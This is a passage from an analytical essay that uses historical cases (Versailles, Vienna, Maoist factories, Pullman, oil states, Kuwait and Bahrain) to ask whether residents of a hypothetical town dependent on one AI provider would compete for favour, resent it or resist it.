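Few of these proposals would give people anything the controller needs. Votes attached to shares would do so only while courts enforced them, and computing power would do so only while people physically held the machines and the controller couldn't easily make more.

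Some of the proposals would also conflict with each other. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers could avoid a token tax because no provider bills it. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* suggests that governments could keep an international register of advanced chips to find such companies. The same register would show Kelby's controller which residents had the means to manage without it.

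## Do people compete for favour when one ruler or employer supplies nearly everything?

People competed for favour at Versailles under Louis XIV, where we would most expect dependence to turn people into courtiers. But historians of the royal household and the provinces describe a king with less discretion than his legend suggests, and nobles with far more bargaining power than anyone in Kelby. Chinese state factories resemble Kelby more closely in one way, because they supplied ordinary workers with pay, housing and welfare, yet most of those workers never became courtiers.

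### Who went to Versailles

Louis XIV moved his court to Versailles in 1682. Between 3,000 and 10,000 people attended it on a given day, many of them commoners who cooked, guarded doors or looked after horses. The French nobility probably numbered around 200,000, though estimates vary widely. Even if all 10,000 had been noble, 95% of the nobility would have been elsewhere. Some household officers served only three or six months a year, so more nobles passed through in a year than attended on any one day.

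French families had to go to court only if they wanted the highest honours, so those content with their land and local standing could stay at home. Tullock's contest predicts roughly this pattern when entry is expensive.

Those who did go wanted household offices, army commands, church posts and pensions. From 1662 to 1695 the crown spent an average of 18.8 million livres a year on the court, and about a quarter of that went on pensions and gifts. The great household offices paid small wages and much larger extras, such as gifts and allowances. They also changed hands for large sums. These figures, in livres, are for around 1680:

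| Office | Yearly wage | Yearly extras | Value of the office | Income as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand chamberlain | 3,600 | 23,600 | 800,000 | 3.4% |
| Captain of the Hundred Swiss (a guard company) | 3,600 | 20,400 | 600,000 | 4.0% |
| Grand master of the wardrobe | 3,500 | 19,600 | 475,000 | 4.9% |
| First valet of the chamber | 700 | 6,000 | 40,000–150,000 | 4.5–17% |

An income of 27,200 livres was a modest return on 800,000 livres. The grand chamberlain presumably also valued other benefits, above all regular access to the king, which helped him find posts for relatives and clients.

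Courtiers also had to spend according to their rank, and many went bankrupt maintaining houses that suited it, according to a Kirkus Reviews notice of Elias's book. A resident of Kelby who borrowed against next year's credit to entertain the housing officer would be in a similar position, although she would still have a flat and access to a clinic if she failed to win the officer's favour.

### How freely Louis could choose

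It was hard for the king to take away an office worth hundreds of thousands of livres, because its holder would demand compensation. While their fathers were still alive, sons could also secure the right to succeed them. From the later seventeenth century until the Revolution, a small group of families held the highest court offices, and the king could redistribute these offices only within narrow limits. Kelby's controller, who could give a hill house to anyone and take it back the following week, would have much more discretion than Louis had over the office of grand chamberlain.

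The Habsburg emperors in Vienna had more freedom than Louis to choose who held court offices. Nobody could formally buy an office, no family had a right to one, and a new emperor could replace the people his predecessor had chosen. Court income probably made up a smaller share of a Viennese courtier's total income than of a French one's. If a lot of money from a ruler were enough to make people submissive, the French should have been more submissive than the Viennese.

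French princes and dukes were more troublesome than the nobles in Vienna, who were generally more deferential. The French would defend their rank even if it caused an uproar and angered the king. The ruler's discretion over what nobles received seems to explain this difference better than the amount of money does. A noble whose office is practically his own property can be difficult with less risk of losing it. By the same reasoning, a resident of Kelby who gets her whole income under a rule she trusts may speak more freely than a neighbour who gets a tenth of his at the housing officer's discretion.

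The comparison is imperfect because the two courts differed in other ways. Viennese nobles needed the emperor's help to rise to the higher ranks of the Holy Roman Empire, while the greatest French families already stood closer in rank to their king.

### What Saint-Simon saw

The idea that Louis managed his nobles through small favours comes largely from the duc de Saint-Simon, a sharp observer who lived at Versailles. He was also a disappointed man. He had left the army early, although military command was very important to French nobles, and after he fell into minor disfavour he received only one task in three years. He despised the ministers Louis had raised from families that Saint-Simon considered low, and he was appalled that the king married his illegitimate children into the noblest houses in France.

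These grievances gave Saint-Simon reason to see any arrangement that went against him as a deliberate snub. He is therefore a good source on what courtiers noticed and minded, but a less reliable one on what the king intended.

Duindam notes that the most frequently cited examples of Louis XIV manipulating his courtiers come from Saint-Simon's accounts of the king's morning and evening bedside ceremonies. Rank decided almost everything at these ceremonies. The candlestick Louis awarded each evening was the one small honour he could give to whomever he liked. In 1688 he had to wait glumly while two dignitaries settled which of them had the right to hand him his overcoat. Duindam takes open rivalry during ceremonies as a sign of a ruler's weakness, which seems right in this case, since Louis gained nothing from the wait.

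European courts often grew fastest in a crisis, when powerful officeholders took over the ruler's right to make appointments and brought in their own followers, so a large court was not a sign of a ruler's strength. Louis XIV sharply cut the size of his court in the 1660s, after two successive chief ministers, the cardinals Richelieu and Mazarin, had long controlled royal patronage and used it to build their own networks.

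Louis did play people off against one another, but mainly through appointments. In his memoirs, he repeatedly stresses the importance of handing out honours himself. He also relied on several ministers instead of one, so that each minister's jealousy would check the others' ambitions. This worked well while he was vigorous. In his last decades, after his two leading ministers had died and the wars had started to go badly, he became less certain and leaned more on other people, including his second wife, Madame de Maintenon. Duindam finds very few long-lived rulers who stayed in control to the end, because managing rivals this way takes unusual judgement and stamina. A controller with tireless AI advisers might be able to keep this up for longer.

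Courtiers close in rank competed for the same posts, so they looked for allies above or below themselves. Alliances between patrons and clients tended to outlast those between equals, which were usually brief. In Kelby, two engineers who both wanted the last hill house would each have more reason to befriend the housing officer's secretary than to cooperate with each other. This hinders collective resistance, which depends on people with similar interests acting together.

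### Did the court tame the nobility?

Elias thought court life had turned formerly powerful nobles into ornaments. Duindam rejects this for the nobility as a whole. He thinks the comparison with a gilded cage fits the ruler's brothers and other possible heirs, whom dynasties in many parts of the world kept under watch. In France, Louis's court reforms helped a group of noble families gain a near-monopoly of high office over the next century. Many of the nobles he had supposedly tamed had grandchildren in better positions than their own.

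*Unspoken Assumptions* (1998), an article on political speech at Louis's court, is closer to Elias's view. It argues that the king and his officials accumulated power by restraining public political speech and by displaying their power in rituals of submission and in fortresses.

Both accounts may be right. A duke could be richer and better connected than his grandfather and still have lost any safe way to oppose the king in public. That would be a mild form of the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, although the duke kept much private influence that an ordinary dependent of an AI provider would never have.

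### Brokers between the king and the provinces

Louis XIV could not govern France from Versailles alone. Between 1610 and 1661, the country went through noble revolts, popular risings and sporadic civil wars. *Absolutism and class*, the opening chapter of William Beik's 1985 study of the province of Languedoc, examines how Louis then ruled more effectively than the kings just before him. The older explanation, that he simply cracked down, became harder to believe once historians recognised how deep the discontent had been.

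Beik (2005), in *The Absolutism of Louis XIV as Social Collaboration*, reports that most specialists had come to accept that the king ruled by working with powerful elites at court, in Paris and in the provinces. The king and these elites negotiated, compromised and shared out resources, which kept the elites above everyone else. On this account, nobles were partners as well as petitioners, and the peasants who paid for the arrangement had little part in the bargain.

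Royal patronage relied heavily on brokers. Kettering argues in *Patrons, Brokers, and Clients in Seventeenth-Century France* that the crown took control of patronage from provincial governors and great nobles, who might turn against the crown, and gave it to regional notables who cooperated with ministers in Paris. A minister who wanted support in a distant town could work through one of these brokers, a local man whose influence now depended on the minister.

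*Brokerage at the court of Louis XIV* (Kettering, 1993) describes brokers who, for a fee, negotiated between someone who had patronage to grant and someone who wanted it and could offer something in return. Patrons and clients usually had a personal bond, but a broker provided a service for money and owed the customer nothing afterwards. Judges, clergymen, army commanders and anybody with a well-placed relative could act as brokers.

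Louis XIV insisted on supervising the distribution of royal patronage himself, so nobles came to find it easier to get favours at Versailles than at home. They travelled there and looked for a courtier to help them. A courtier's influence depended largely on how close he was to the king.

Centralising favours therefore did not get rid of brokers. Suppose five neighbourhood committees in Kelby award the hill houses, and each has a few members who can be persuaded over dinner. If a single office took over the decision, those members would lose their influence, but a friend of the new housing officer could make a lot of money by helping other people get houses.

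### What the nobles had that Kelby's residents lack

In 1628 the duc de La Rochefoucauld arrived at the siege of La Rochelle with 1,500 nobles from Poitou and told the king that every one of them was a relative. A king had to take a man with such a following seriously, whatever he thought of him.

Followings like this became rarer by the end of the century. Carroll (2003), reviewing a collection of Kettering's essays, lists the reasons she gives. Great households became more expensive, and magnates who moved to court lost touch with their home regions. The crown took over military patronage, the sale of offices spread, and ministers built their own networks. Aristocrats increasingly became brokers of royal posts instead of patrons in their own right.

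Carroll accepts the outline but thinks historians have overestimated the magnates' earlier independence from the crown. He also cites newer research showing that the royal army grew with the help of aristocratic patronage. Royal and noble power could increase together because each side had something the other could use. Duindam (2024) extends this point beyond France in *A Global Social History of Princes, Courts and Elites*, describing court elites as the people who connected a ruler with the provinces.

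Versailles is a limited guide to life under a single AI provider, mainly because the nobles had bargaining power. They had land, local authority and relatives who would fight, and the king needed officers for his army and cooperation in the provinces. He gave them pensions and near-hereditary offices at least partly to secure that cooperation. Kelby's residents could offer the controller nothing comparable. The nobles competed for favour despite their bargaining power, but that doesn't show that people without any would receive favours worth competing for.

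The evidence from Tokugawa Japan has the same limit. From the seventeenth century the shoguns, its military rulers, made the regional lords spend alternate years in the capital, Edo, and keep their families there. The lords still governed their own domains and had their own armed retainers. They also had to come to Edo, so their presence there is little evidence of whether they wanted favour. According to Duindam, the shoguns were wary of the lords nearest to them in rank, particularly those who had not supported them at the decisive battle of Sekigahara in 1600. The shoguns instead chose advisers from the lower levels of the warrior class, which at times irritated the great lords.

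### Dependence in Chinese state factories

A Chinese state factory under Mao was in some ways more like Kelby. Its workers were ordinary people with no land or armed relatives, and the factory supplied their wages, their housing and much of their welfare. The best-known study of their politics is *Communist Neo-Traditionalism* (1986) by the sociologist Andrew Walder.

Walder relied on official Chinese sources and on long interviews in Hong Kong with people who had once worked in mainland factories. They could talk more freely there than inside a factory, but they were not typical workers. They may have been unhappier or better connected than those who stayed in China, and they were describing workplaces from memory. Walder included an essay on his interviewing methods and a list of his informants, which help readers consider these problems but don't solve them.

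Walder's central idea is "organized dependence", which he divided into three parts. Workers depended on the enterprise economically because it provided goods they could not easily get elsewhere. They depended on management politically because the Communist Party allowed no organisation outside its control. They also depended personally on their superiors, who had broad discretion over what each worker received.

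In an earlier article, *Organized Dependency and Cultures of Authority in Chinese Industry*, Walder (1983) explains that the factories tied workers' opportunities to their attitudes as well as their behaviour. This led to widespread ritualism, in which people displayed political commitment without conviction. A worker who hoped for a better flat had a reason to speak at political meetings even if he had nothing to say, while almost everyone else had a reason to sit quietly and look interested.

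Some workers became activists, who supported the factory's leaders in public and could expect better prospects in return. Their ties to the leaders divided the shop floor, because each activist's show of enthusiasm made the people around him look less loyal. Other workers tried to get what they needed through *guanxi*, personal connections used to exchange help and goods. A worker might find scarce cooking oil for a colleague whose cousin worked at the clinic.

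This only partly supports the court view. Factory leaders had favours to give, and activists competed for them much as courtiers would. But many other workers, who depended on the factory for the same things, complied in public and turned to one another for help instead of competing.

### What Walder's critics add

Job security was one reason more workers did not compete for favour. Womack (1991), in *An Exchange of Views about Basic Chinese Social Organization*, cites a study by Martin Whyte and William Parish which found that 94% of urban Chinese adults had experienced no personal political difficulties under Communist rule, and only 0.3% had lost a job for political reasons. Most people knew they would keep their jobs if they were merely unenthusiastic.

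A factory can supply nearly everything a worker has without giving the worker much reason to flatter anyone, because people have no reason to compete for what they will receive anyway. If a worker's job, flat and medical care are worth 100 credits a year and a supervisor controls all of it, ten rivals in Tullock's contest would spend 90 credits between them. If 90 of those credits are safe and the supervisor controls only the other 10, they would spend 9.

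Walder himself later put more weight on managers' dependence on workers. In a 1989 article that Womack quotes, he wrote that China's reforms had revealed this dependence. Without a labour market, workers had no other job to go to, but they also had a monopoly on the supply of labour, so a manager could not easily replace them. This dependence would protect nobody in Kelby, because the AI system does the work.

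Events in East Germany fit the same explanation. Womack cites an April 1990 report in the newspaper *Die Zeit* on mass firings in factories there, under a headline to the effect that directors had more power than ever. Communist rule was collapsing, but directors had apparently gained power over their workers because they could now dismiss them. One newspaper report is weak evidence, but it suggests that the power to cut people off matters more than how much an employer provides.

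Womack also stresses that people in a work unit had to live together for a long time. He draws on game theory's idea that people who expect to keep dealing with each other do well to start by cooperating. Suppose a foreman gains 10 credits by giving a flat to a crony, and his annoyed workmates then withhold small kindnesses worth 1 credit a month. He comes out ahead if he leaves in six months, but loses overall if he stays for thirty years. An AI controller that needed no kindnesses from residents would have less reason to restrain itself.

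People also courted those who ruled nobody but controlled small, important things. Womack recalls Jean Oi, who studied Chinese villages, describing how everyone tried to please the tractor driver because he decided whose field to plough first. AI that drove the tractors could remove thousands of these petty favours, which would benefit most people, but thousands of people would also lose a little power that they could use to help their friends.

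Womack complains that Walder's definition of neo-traditionalism keeps shifting. Walder starts with a list of elements, expands one of them into a set of features, and then begins again two pages later. The shifting definition matters because Chinese factories combined dependence on one employer with a party that banned rival organisations, and it is hard to tell which of the two produced the activists. The two need not occur together, since a town could depend completely on an AI provider and still have a free newspaper and a tenants' association.

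Elizabeth Perry, another specialist on China, objected that Walder had generalised too far across different kinds of factory and worker, and had underestimated workers' ability to act for themselves. Her later research on the Shanghai strikes of 1957 supports the objection. Apprentices, temporary workers and employees of smaller firms newly under state control were prominent in those strikes, and many of them lacked the benefits that permanent workers in large state factories had. Dependence on the state may have kept privileged workers from protesting while giving others a reason to strike.

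Benefits from an employer are not necessarily bad for people. Womack joked that he had done fieldwork on similar benefits at Cambridge University and found them "all quite pleasant". Unlike Cambridge academics, though, Chinese factory workers usually could not find another job.

### A company town that went on strike

Pullman, Illinois, shows how quickly people who have quietly depended on one company can start to resist it. George Pullman, who made railway carriages, built the town south of Chicago in the early 1880s. His company owned the houses, the shop premises and the church building, and could end a family's lease with ten days' notice.

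The economist Richard Ely visited Pullman in 1884 and wrote about it in *Harper's* the following year. He admired the houses and streets, but found that residents were afraid to criticise the company openly. He also heard repeated complaints that each new boss gave the desirable jobs to his own friends. Ely called the arrangement "benevolent, well-wishing feudalism". At this stage the town had favouritism, private resentment and very little open opposition, which is close to what the court view would predict.

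In the depression that began in 1893, the Pullman company cut wages by about a quarter on average but left rents unchanged. A family that had earned $40 a month and paid $14 in rent would have had $16 left after the cut, down from $26. Many workers joined the American Railway Union. In May 1894 a committee of employees took their grievances to the company. The company soon laid off three committee members, and the workers went on strike. Railway workers across much of the country then refused to handle trains with Pullman carriages, until federal troops and court orders broke the strike that summer. In 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to sell the property it didn't need for manufacturing.

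The earlier complaints about favouritism had divided people, because when one man lost a promotion, another got it. The wage cut gave almost everyone the same grievance at the same time. The strikers could also withhold their labour, and they had allies outside the town. A controller in Kelby who wanted to avoid a similar revolt might trim one district's credit this year and another's the next, so that most residents were never angry at once.

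### When people competed, resented and resisted

People competed for favour when a superior could give something valuable to one person and refuse it to another much like them. Dependence alone did not make them compete. French courtiers had secure offices but still fought over the remaining honours. Most Chinese workers relied on their factory for far more of what they needed, yet they mostly stayed out of the competition.

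| Setting | What a superior could give or refuse | Why the superior needed people | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles | Pensions, commands and some offices | Officers and local authority | Some great nobles competed, and most nobles stayed away |
| Vienna | Court offices and higher titles | Administrators and loans | Courtiers competed more deferentially |
| Chinese state factories | Promotion and better benefits | A workforce that managers could not replace | Activists competed, and others complied and helped one another |
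| Pullman | Jobs, promotions and leases | Skilled labour | Residents complained privately, then went on strike |

Resentment was strongest where people could see a neighbour rewarded for loyalty or friendship. Chinese workers knew which colleagues had spoken at meetings and which had been given flats. At Versailles, most of what people received depended on rank, so a duke who went first through a door was exercising a right rather than enjoying a favour, though others still disputed the right. A controller who published every decision about the hill houses would make favouritism easier to prove, but could also make the whole town angrier about it.

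To resist together, people needed a shared loss and some way to harm the ruler or employer responsible. Pullman's workers had both. The French nobles who rebelled before 1661 had armed followers, but once at court they wanted the same posts as their peers, which made it harder to act together. The Shanghai strikers of 1957 could stop work, and many shared a grievance about having been left out.

Four or five settings can't establish general laws, and writers chose several of them because something dramatic happened there. In each setting, the superior also needed soldiers, administrators or workers, which might not be true in Kelby. Favour-seeking could survive without that need, but the other responses depended on it much more. Managers had to put up with unenthusiastic workers partly because they could not replace them, and the Pullman strike hurt the company because it needed workers to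 build its carriages. If AI did the work, Kelby's residents could still compete for the hill houses, but would find it much harder to ignore the housing officer or defeat him.

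## Do rulers with their own income stop answering to the people?

An oil government needs very few of its people to earn its income, so in this respect it resembles Kelby's controller more closely than Louis XIV or George Pullman did. Rentier theory predicts that such a government will answer to its citizens less than one that has to tax them. Political scientists have tested this prediction for about twenty-five years and still disagree about how strong the effect is.

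### Does oil money keep dictators in power?

Ross's 2001 study compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, measuring reliance on oil by the value of fuel exports as a share of GDP and scoring democracy from 0 to 10. Ross allowed for income, the share of Muslims in the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. Oil lowered the democracy score by about 1.5 points in a country as reliant on it as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to them instead of the state.

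Oil did more harm to democracy in poor countries. In Ross's model, a field producing $10 billion of oil a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000.

This method's weakness is that oil countries differ from other countries in more ways than any list of control variables can cover. Saudi Arabia might have been an absolute monarchy without any oil. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself over time (country fixed effects). Ross tried this and reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect. Most of his other variables also lost significance, so 27 years of data may have been too few for this test.

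Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo built on this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They worried that something else might cause both oil reliance and dictatorship. For example, bad government might ruin a country's other industries and leave it with only oil to sell. They collected data going back to 1800, and their main analysis, which covered 163 countries, found no sign that oil made a country less democratic. The estimated effect was slightly positive. They also examined 53 countries that relied on natural resources. As resource wealth rose, democracy fell in eight of them, rose in 19, and showed no clear pattern in the other 26.

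Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data but let the effect of oil change around 1980. Even a simple count of how often dictatorships became democracies shows the difference:

| Yearly chance of becoming a democracy | Less than $100 of oil per person | At least $100 per person | At least $500 per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

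At the later rates, a dictatorship with little or no oil had about a 56% chance of becoming a democracy at some point in those 22 years. The chance was 29% for an oil producer and 15% for a major one.

Andersen and Ross think the change came about because governments began to collect most of the oil profits themselves. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then renegotiated contracts or seized the companies' assets. According to one estimate they cite, the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Rulers could then afford to resist the wave of democratisation that ended many other dictatorships in the 1980s and 1990s. Andersen and Ross acknowledge that they cannot prove this, because they lack reliable data on the nationalisations.

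If they are right, it matters whether governments or companies collect the rent from AI. A government that let an AI company keep its profits would still need other taxpayers, as many oil governments did before the 1970s. But in Kelby the company itself might decide who gets a house, and we can learn little from studies of governments about how a private provider would behave.

### Why the same data gave two answers

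Countries produced very little oil for most of the two centuries Haber and Menaldo studied. No country produced $100 worth per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. An average over such a long period can hide a recent change. If oil had no effect for 175 years and then lowered democracy scores by 7 points for 30 years, the average effect over the whole period would be only about 1 point.

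Comparing oil countries only with their own past can also make oil look harmless, or even helpful, when it has slowed their progress toward democracy. Suppose their average democracy score rises from 20 to 30 out of 100 while the average for countries without oil rises from 30 to 60. If the two groups would have gained equally without oil, oil reduced the first group's gain by 20 points. Andersen and Ross found that the 34 oil producers on Haber and Menaldo's list became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but more slowly than other countries.

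The two sides also disagree about how quickly oil money should affect politics. Haber and Menaldo mostly looked for changes from one year to the next. Many governments with oil income save money in good years and borrow in bad ones, so a fall in revenue may take several years to reach public services. When Andersen and Ross looked at changes over five years, the estimate was almost five times as large, as one would expect if the effect built up steadily.

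Missing data caused some of the disagreement. Researchers usually drop a country from the analysis in any year for which they lack a figure, and the countries that don't publish figures are often dictatorships. Lall (2016) instead estimated the missing values and reran several of the leading studies. The new results were largely consistent in showing that oil had hindered democracy, but only since the nationalisations.

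I would still be wary of treating the size of the effect as settled.

The estimated effect of oil on democracy depends heavily on which year marks the change. An extra $2,618 of oil per person, which is one standard deviation, lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change is dated to 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984. Even with the later date, Andersen and Ross calculate that oil explains only about 3% of the variation in producers' scores over time.

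The broader reviews mostly support a real effect, though its size is uncertain. After hundreds of further studies, Ross (2015) judged the evidence robust that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013), a meta-analysis, found a negative association between oil and democracy that was large enough to matter but varied considerably between regions and institutions. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, regard the question as unresolved, partly because researchers measure rents badly. Two barrels that sell for the same price can yield very different rents, since one may cost $10 to extract and the other $60.

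### Countries that were already democracies

Oil seems to help dictators stay in power much more than it turns democracies into dictatorships. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 countries that found oil with weighted combinations of similar countries that did not. Most of the 12 became less democratic in the long run than their comparison groups, but those that had been highly democratic beforehand did not. Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not transformed politics in Guyana, which recently became a major producer, in the way the theory predicts.

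Elections alone may not be enough protection, however. Brazil divides offshore oil royalties among its municipalities in a nearly random way, which lets researchers compare otherwise similar towns. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, find that the money helped incumbents win re-election where institutions were weak. They expected mayors in those places to spend it on favours for voters. A Kelby council with independent auditors and courts would therefore be better placed to receive the provider's money than one that planned to set them up afterwards.

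### When the oil starts to run out

If oil money protects rulers, they should become more accountable when they lose it. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tested this in 36 countries whose production per person had peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of about 9 points on a 100-point scale, relative to the general trend among these countries, and by about 13 points for countries whose production peaked after 1980.

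The order of events fits the theory. Government revenue began to fall about a year after the peak and was roughly 10 percentage points of GDP lower after ten years. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. State violence did not increase and eventually declined, so these governments were apparently unable or unwilling to use force to make up for the lost money.

The result here also depends on the comparison group. Relative to countries without oil, the producers that peaked after 1980 were falling behind before the peak and roughly held their position afterwards. Andersen and colleagues consider the decline in oil the most plausible explanation for the political change, but they are cautious about claiming that it was the cause. For Kelby, the result is only partly encouraging, because the provider's income might never peak.

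### Do people watch tax money more closely?

Comparisons between countries can't easily show whether citizens demand less from a government that doesn't tax them, because the government might instead have more money to buy off or suppress its opponents. Experiments can separate these explanations by changing where people think public money comes from.

Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, ran an experiment with 1,863 people in Blora, a district in Central Java, Indonesia, in the months before a local election. One group paid a simulated tax to the district government and heard how much of its budget came from taxes. The other group paid nothing and heard how much came from windfalls, such as transfers from the central government. Paler then surveyed everyone and invited them to join a postcard campaign, to test whether they would make a small effort as well as state an opinion.

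People in the tax group were more willing to monitor the government and to turn against the incumbent. They felt more strongly that the budget belonged to them, but there was little evidence that they became more active in politics generally. Paler also told some people how the district actually spent its money. Among them, the windfall group cared as much about misuse as the tax group did, so the windfall had made people less curious about waste but not more tolerant of it. If the same is true in Kelby, a newspaper that published the controller's accounts every month might have much of the effect that taxes have elsewhere.

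Jonathan Weigel studied a real tax in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020). The provincial government sent collectors door to door in a random selection of the study's 356 neighbourhoods in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Most residents had never been asked to pay a formal tax. In the neighbourhoods the collectors visited, 11.6% paid the property tax, compared with 0.1% in the others.

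Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with the government or submit an evaluation of its work. This was an increase of 31%, which implies a rise from roughly 16% to 21%. Taking part cost the average person about a day's household income. Far more people received a visit than paid, so being asked to pay may have been enough to convince residents that the government was worth talking to. They came to believe that it had more revenue and a greater responsibility to provide services. Weigel's experiment compares collecting a tax with not collecting one, so it can't show how people would have reacted if the government had received a windfall.

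Brandon de la Cuesta, Lucy Martin, Helen Milner and Daniel Nielson made that comparison in six experiments in Ghana and Uganda, reported in *Foreign Aid, Oil Revenues, and Political Accountability* (2021). They varied whether people heard about money from taxes, oil or foreign aid, and measured how willing they were to hold the government to account for it. The source made little or no difference, which seriously weakens the claim that people naturally care less about money they didn't pay in.

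A sense of ownership may reconcile these results, since people can feel that oil belongs to the nation and therefore to them. Alvarado et al. (2024) tested this in Peruvian districts that receive fees from mining companies. They kept the size of the budget constant and varied its source and how strongly they presented it as the citizens' own money. They could strengthen people's sense of ownership more easily over taxes than over mining fees, but many people knew so little about the taxes they paid that they felt little ownership over those either.

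These experiments measured small political acts in places where people could usually criticise officials without much danger. They don't show that taxing a dictator's subjects would bring him down. Ross cites the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who found that harsh taxes in the region had caused revolts but not demands for democracy. The Kelby electrician might care a lot about how the controller spends its income but have no safe way to act on that concern.

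### Brokers in Saudi Arabia

In the Gulf states, people who pay little tax still put a lot of effort into dealing with the government. Steffen Hertog's *Princes, Brokers, and Bureaucrats* (2010) describes how the Saudi royal family used oil money to build a large state out of separate fiefdoms. A prince or a trusted commoner ran each one and dealt with the senior royals above him, but the fiefdoms rarely cooperated. A few, such as the petrochemicals company SABIC, worked very well because the leadership protected their managers from people seeking favours, while many others mainly provided jobs.

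Brokers operated at every level of this system. A prince might help a foreign company win a contract, while a clerk's cousin might get a stalled application moving. Saudis call such connections *wasta*, and ordinary citizens needed them for small things as well as large ones. This brokerage resembled the trade in introductions at Versailles, but involved far more people and had no single centre. Someone who could get a permit through a cousin had less reason to join strangers in demanding a fair procedure for everyone.

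The system limited the rulers too. They could create a new agency fairly easily, but once thousands of people had jobs and privileges in it, changing what those people did was hard. For instance, when the government tried to move Saudis into private jobs held by foreigners, some well-connected citizens were making money by obtaining and selling visas for foreign workers. Kelby's controller would have less trouble of this kind, since AI clerks would have no relatives to favor and no salaries to protect.

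Generous spending also made enemies. Gwenn Okruhlik argued in 1999 that the way the Saudi government distributed oil money had helped create an opposition, because people could see which families and regions it favoured. The residents of Pullman had complained similarly that bosses gave the best jobs to their friends.

### Why Kuwait had a parliament and the Emirates did not

Oil income alone does not determine how a country is governed. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates both have very high oil income per citizen, hereditary rulers and large populations of foreign workers, but their legislatures have had different powers. For most of the time since 1963, Kuwait had an elected National Assembly that could question ministers and force them out one at a time. In 2006 it voted to remove an emir who was too ill to rule. The Emirates' Federal National Council can only advise. Since 2006 voters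 have chosen half of its forty members, but the rulers decide who may vote.

Michael Herb, in *The Wages of Oil* (2014), attributes much of this difference to Iraq, whose threats made Kuwait's rulers need their citizens' loyalty even though they didn't need their money. When Iraq claimed Kuwait in 1961, the emir wanted his people's support and agreed to a constitution with an elected assembly. A later emir closed the assembly in 1986, but after Iraq invaded in 1990, the exiled ruling family again needed support at home and abroad, and Kuwait held new elections in 1992.

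The assembly also had drawbacks. Most Kuwaiti citizens work for the state, so they gain more from higher public salaries than from private companies that mainly employ foreigners. Their deputies often blocked projects that business leaders wanted. Herb thinks this helps explain why the Emirates, and Dubai in particular, diversified their economies more successfully than Kuwait did. A council in Kelby might likewise choose larger credits this year over machines that would make the town richer later.

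Some deputies also became brokers who helped voters get government jobs, permits or medical treatment abroad. Kuwaitis call them "service deputies". The government could make such a deputy more useful to his voters by granting his requests, which gave him a reason to support it. A vote therefore gave citizens some control over the government and another way to ask it for favours.

Government payments did not prevent protests in Kuwait in 2011. In January the emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,500, and more than a year of free basic food. That November, after allegations that members of the assembly had taken bribes, protesters stormed the assembly building, and the prime minister resigned within two weeks.

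### Benefits and loyalty in Bahrain

Bahrain is a harder test of whether benefits buy loyalty, because its ruling family is Sunni and a large part of its population is Shia. Justin Gengler ran a national survey there in 2009 and reports the results in *Group Conflict and Political Mobilization in Bahrain and the Arab Gulf* (2015). People's religious community predicted their political views much better than their material circumstances did, and citizens who were doing well were not reliably happier with the government.

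The government largely kept Shia citizens out of the police and army, while recruiting Sunni foreigners and giving some of them citizenship. Even a comfortable Shia accountant could therefore resent how the state treated Shia citizens. In February 2011 the king promised every family 1,000 dinars, about $2,650. Mass protests began a few days later, and in March troops from neighbouring monarchies entered the country to support the government.

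A survey can't show how Bahrainis would have behaved without any benefits, and some people may have hidden their opinions from the interviewers. But the results fit what happened soon afterwards and count against the idea that a ruler can buy each person's silence separately.

Gulf citizens have often competed for favours, but they have also acted together. They looked for *wasta* (personal connections) when an official could decide something for one person, such as a promotion or a permit. They acted together when they shared a grievance and already had a way to organise, through an assembly in Kuwait or a religious community in Bahrain. Many people did neither most of the time, perhaps because they were content, afraid or busy.

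### Kuwait since 2024

In May 2024 Kuwait's emir, Sheikh Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, dissolved the National Assembly and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Citizens kept their public jobs and services but lost their main means of influencing the government. This outcome, which did not involve AI, is close to the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The government has since gone further. Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the country's highest court sentenced many members of the dissolved assembly to prison. An appeals court had earlier given some members suspended sentences and fines. People could still go to court over money, though they might not win. Arab Times' *Court axes pay appeal* (2026) reports that in June a Constitutional Court committee rejected a challenge to a Civil Service Commission decision.

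The most important change may be to citizenship. In August 2026 Kuwait's cabinet approved amendments that take political rights away from naturalised citizens and widen the grounds for revoking citizenship, according to The National's *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights* (2026). Under the resulting decree, naturalised Kuwaitis can neither vote nor stand for parliament, Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026) reported. Euronews' *الكويت تشدد قانون الجنسية* (2026), in Arabic, reported that a campaign to revoke citizenship has affected thousands of people.

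Kuwait's benefits mostly follow general rules, which should give officials little discretion. But rules that cover every citizen don't protect anyone the government can stop treating as a citizen. That threat also makes it hard to interpret any silence in Kuwait since 2024, because people who might lose their passport along with their salary have good reason to keep quiet even if the salary hasn't made them loyal.

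### Whom an oil ruler still needs

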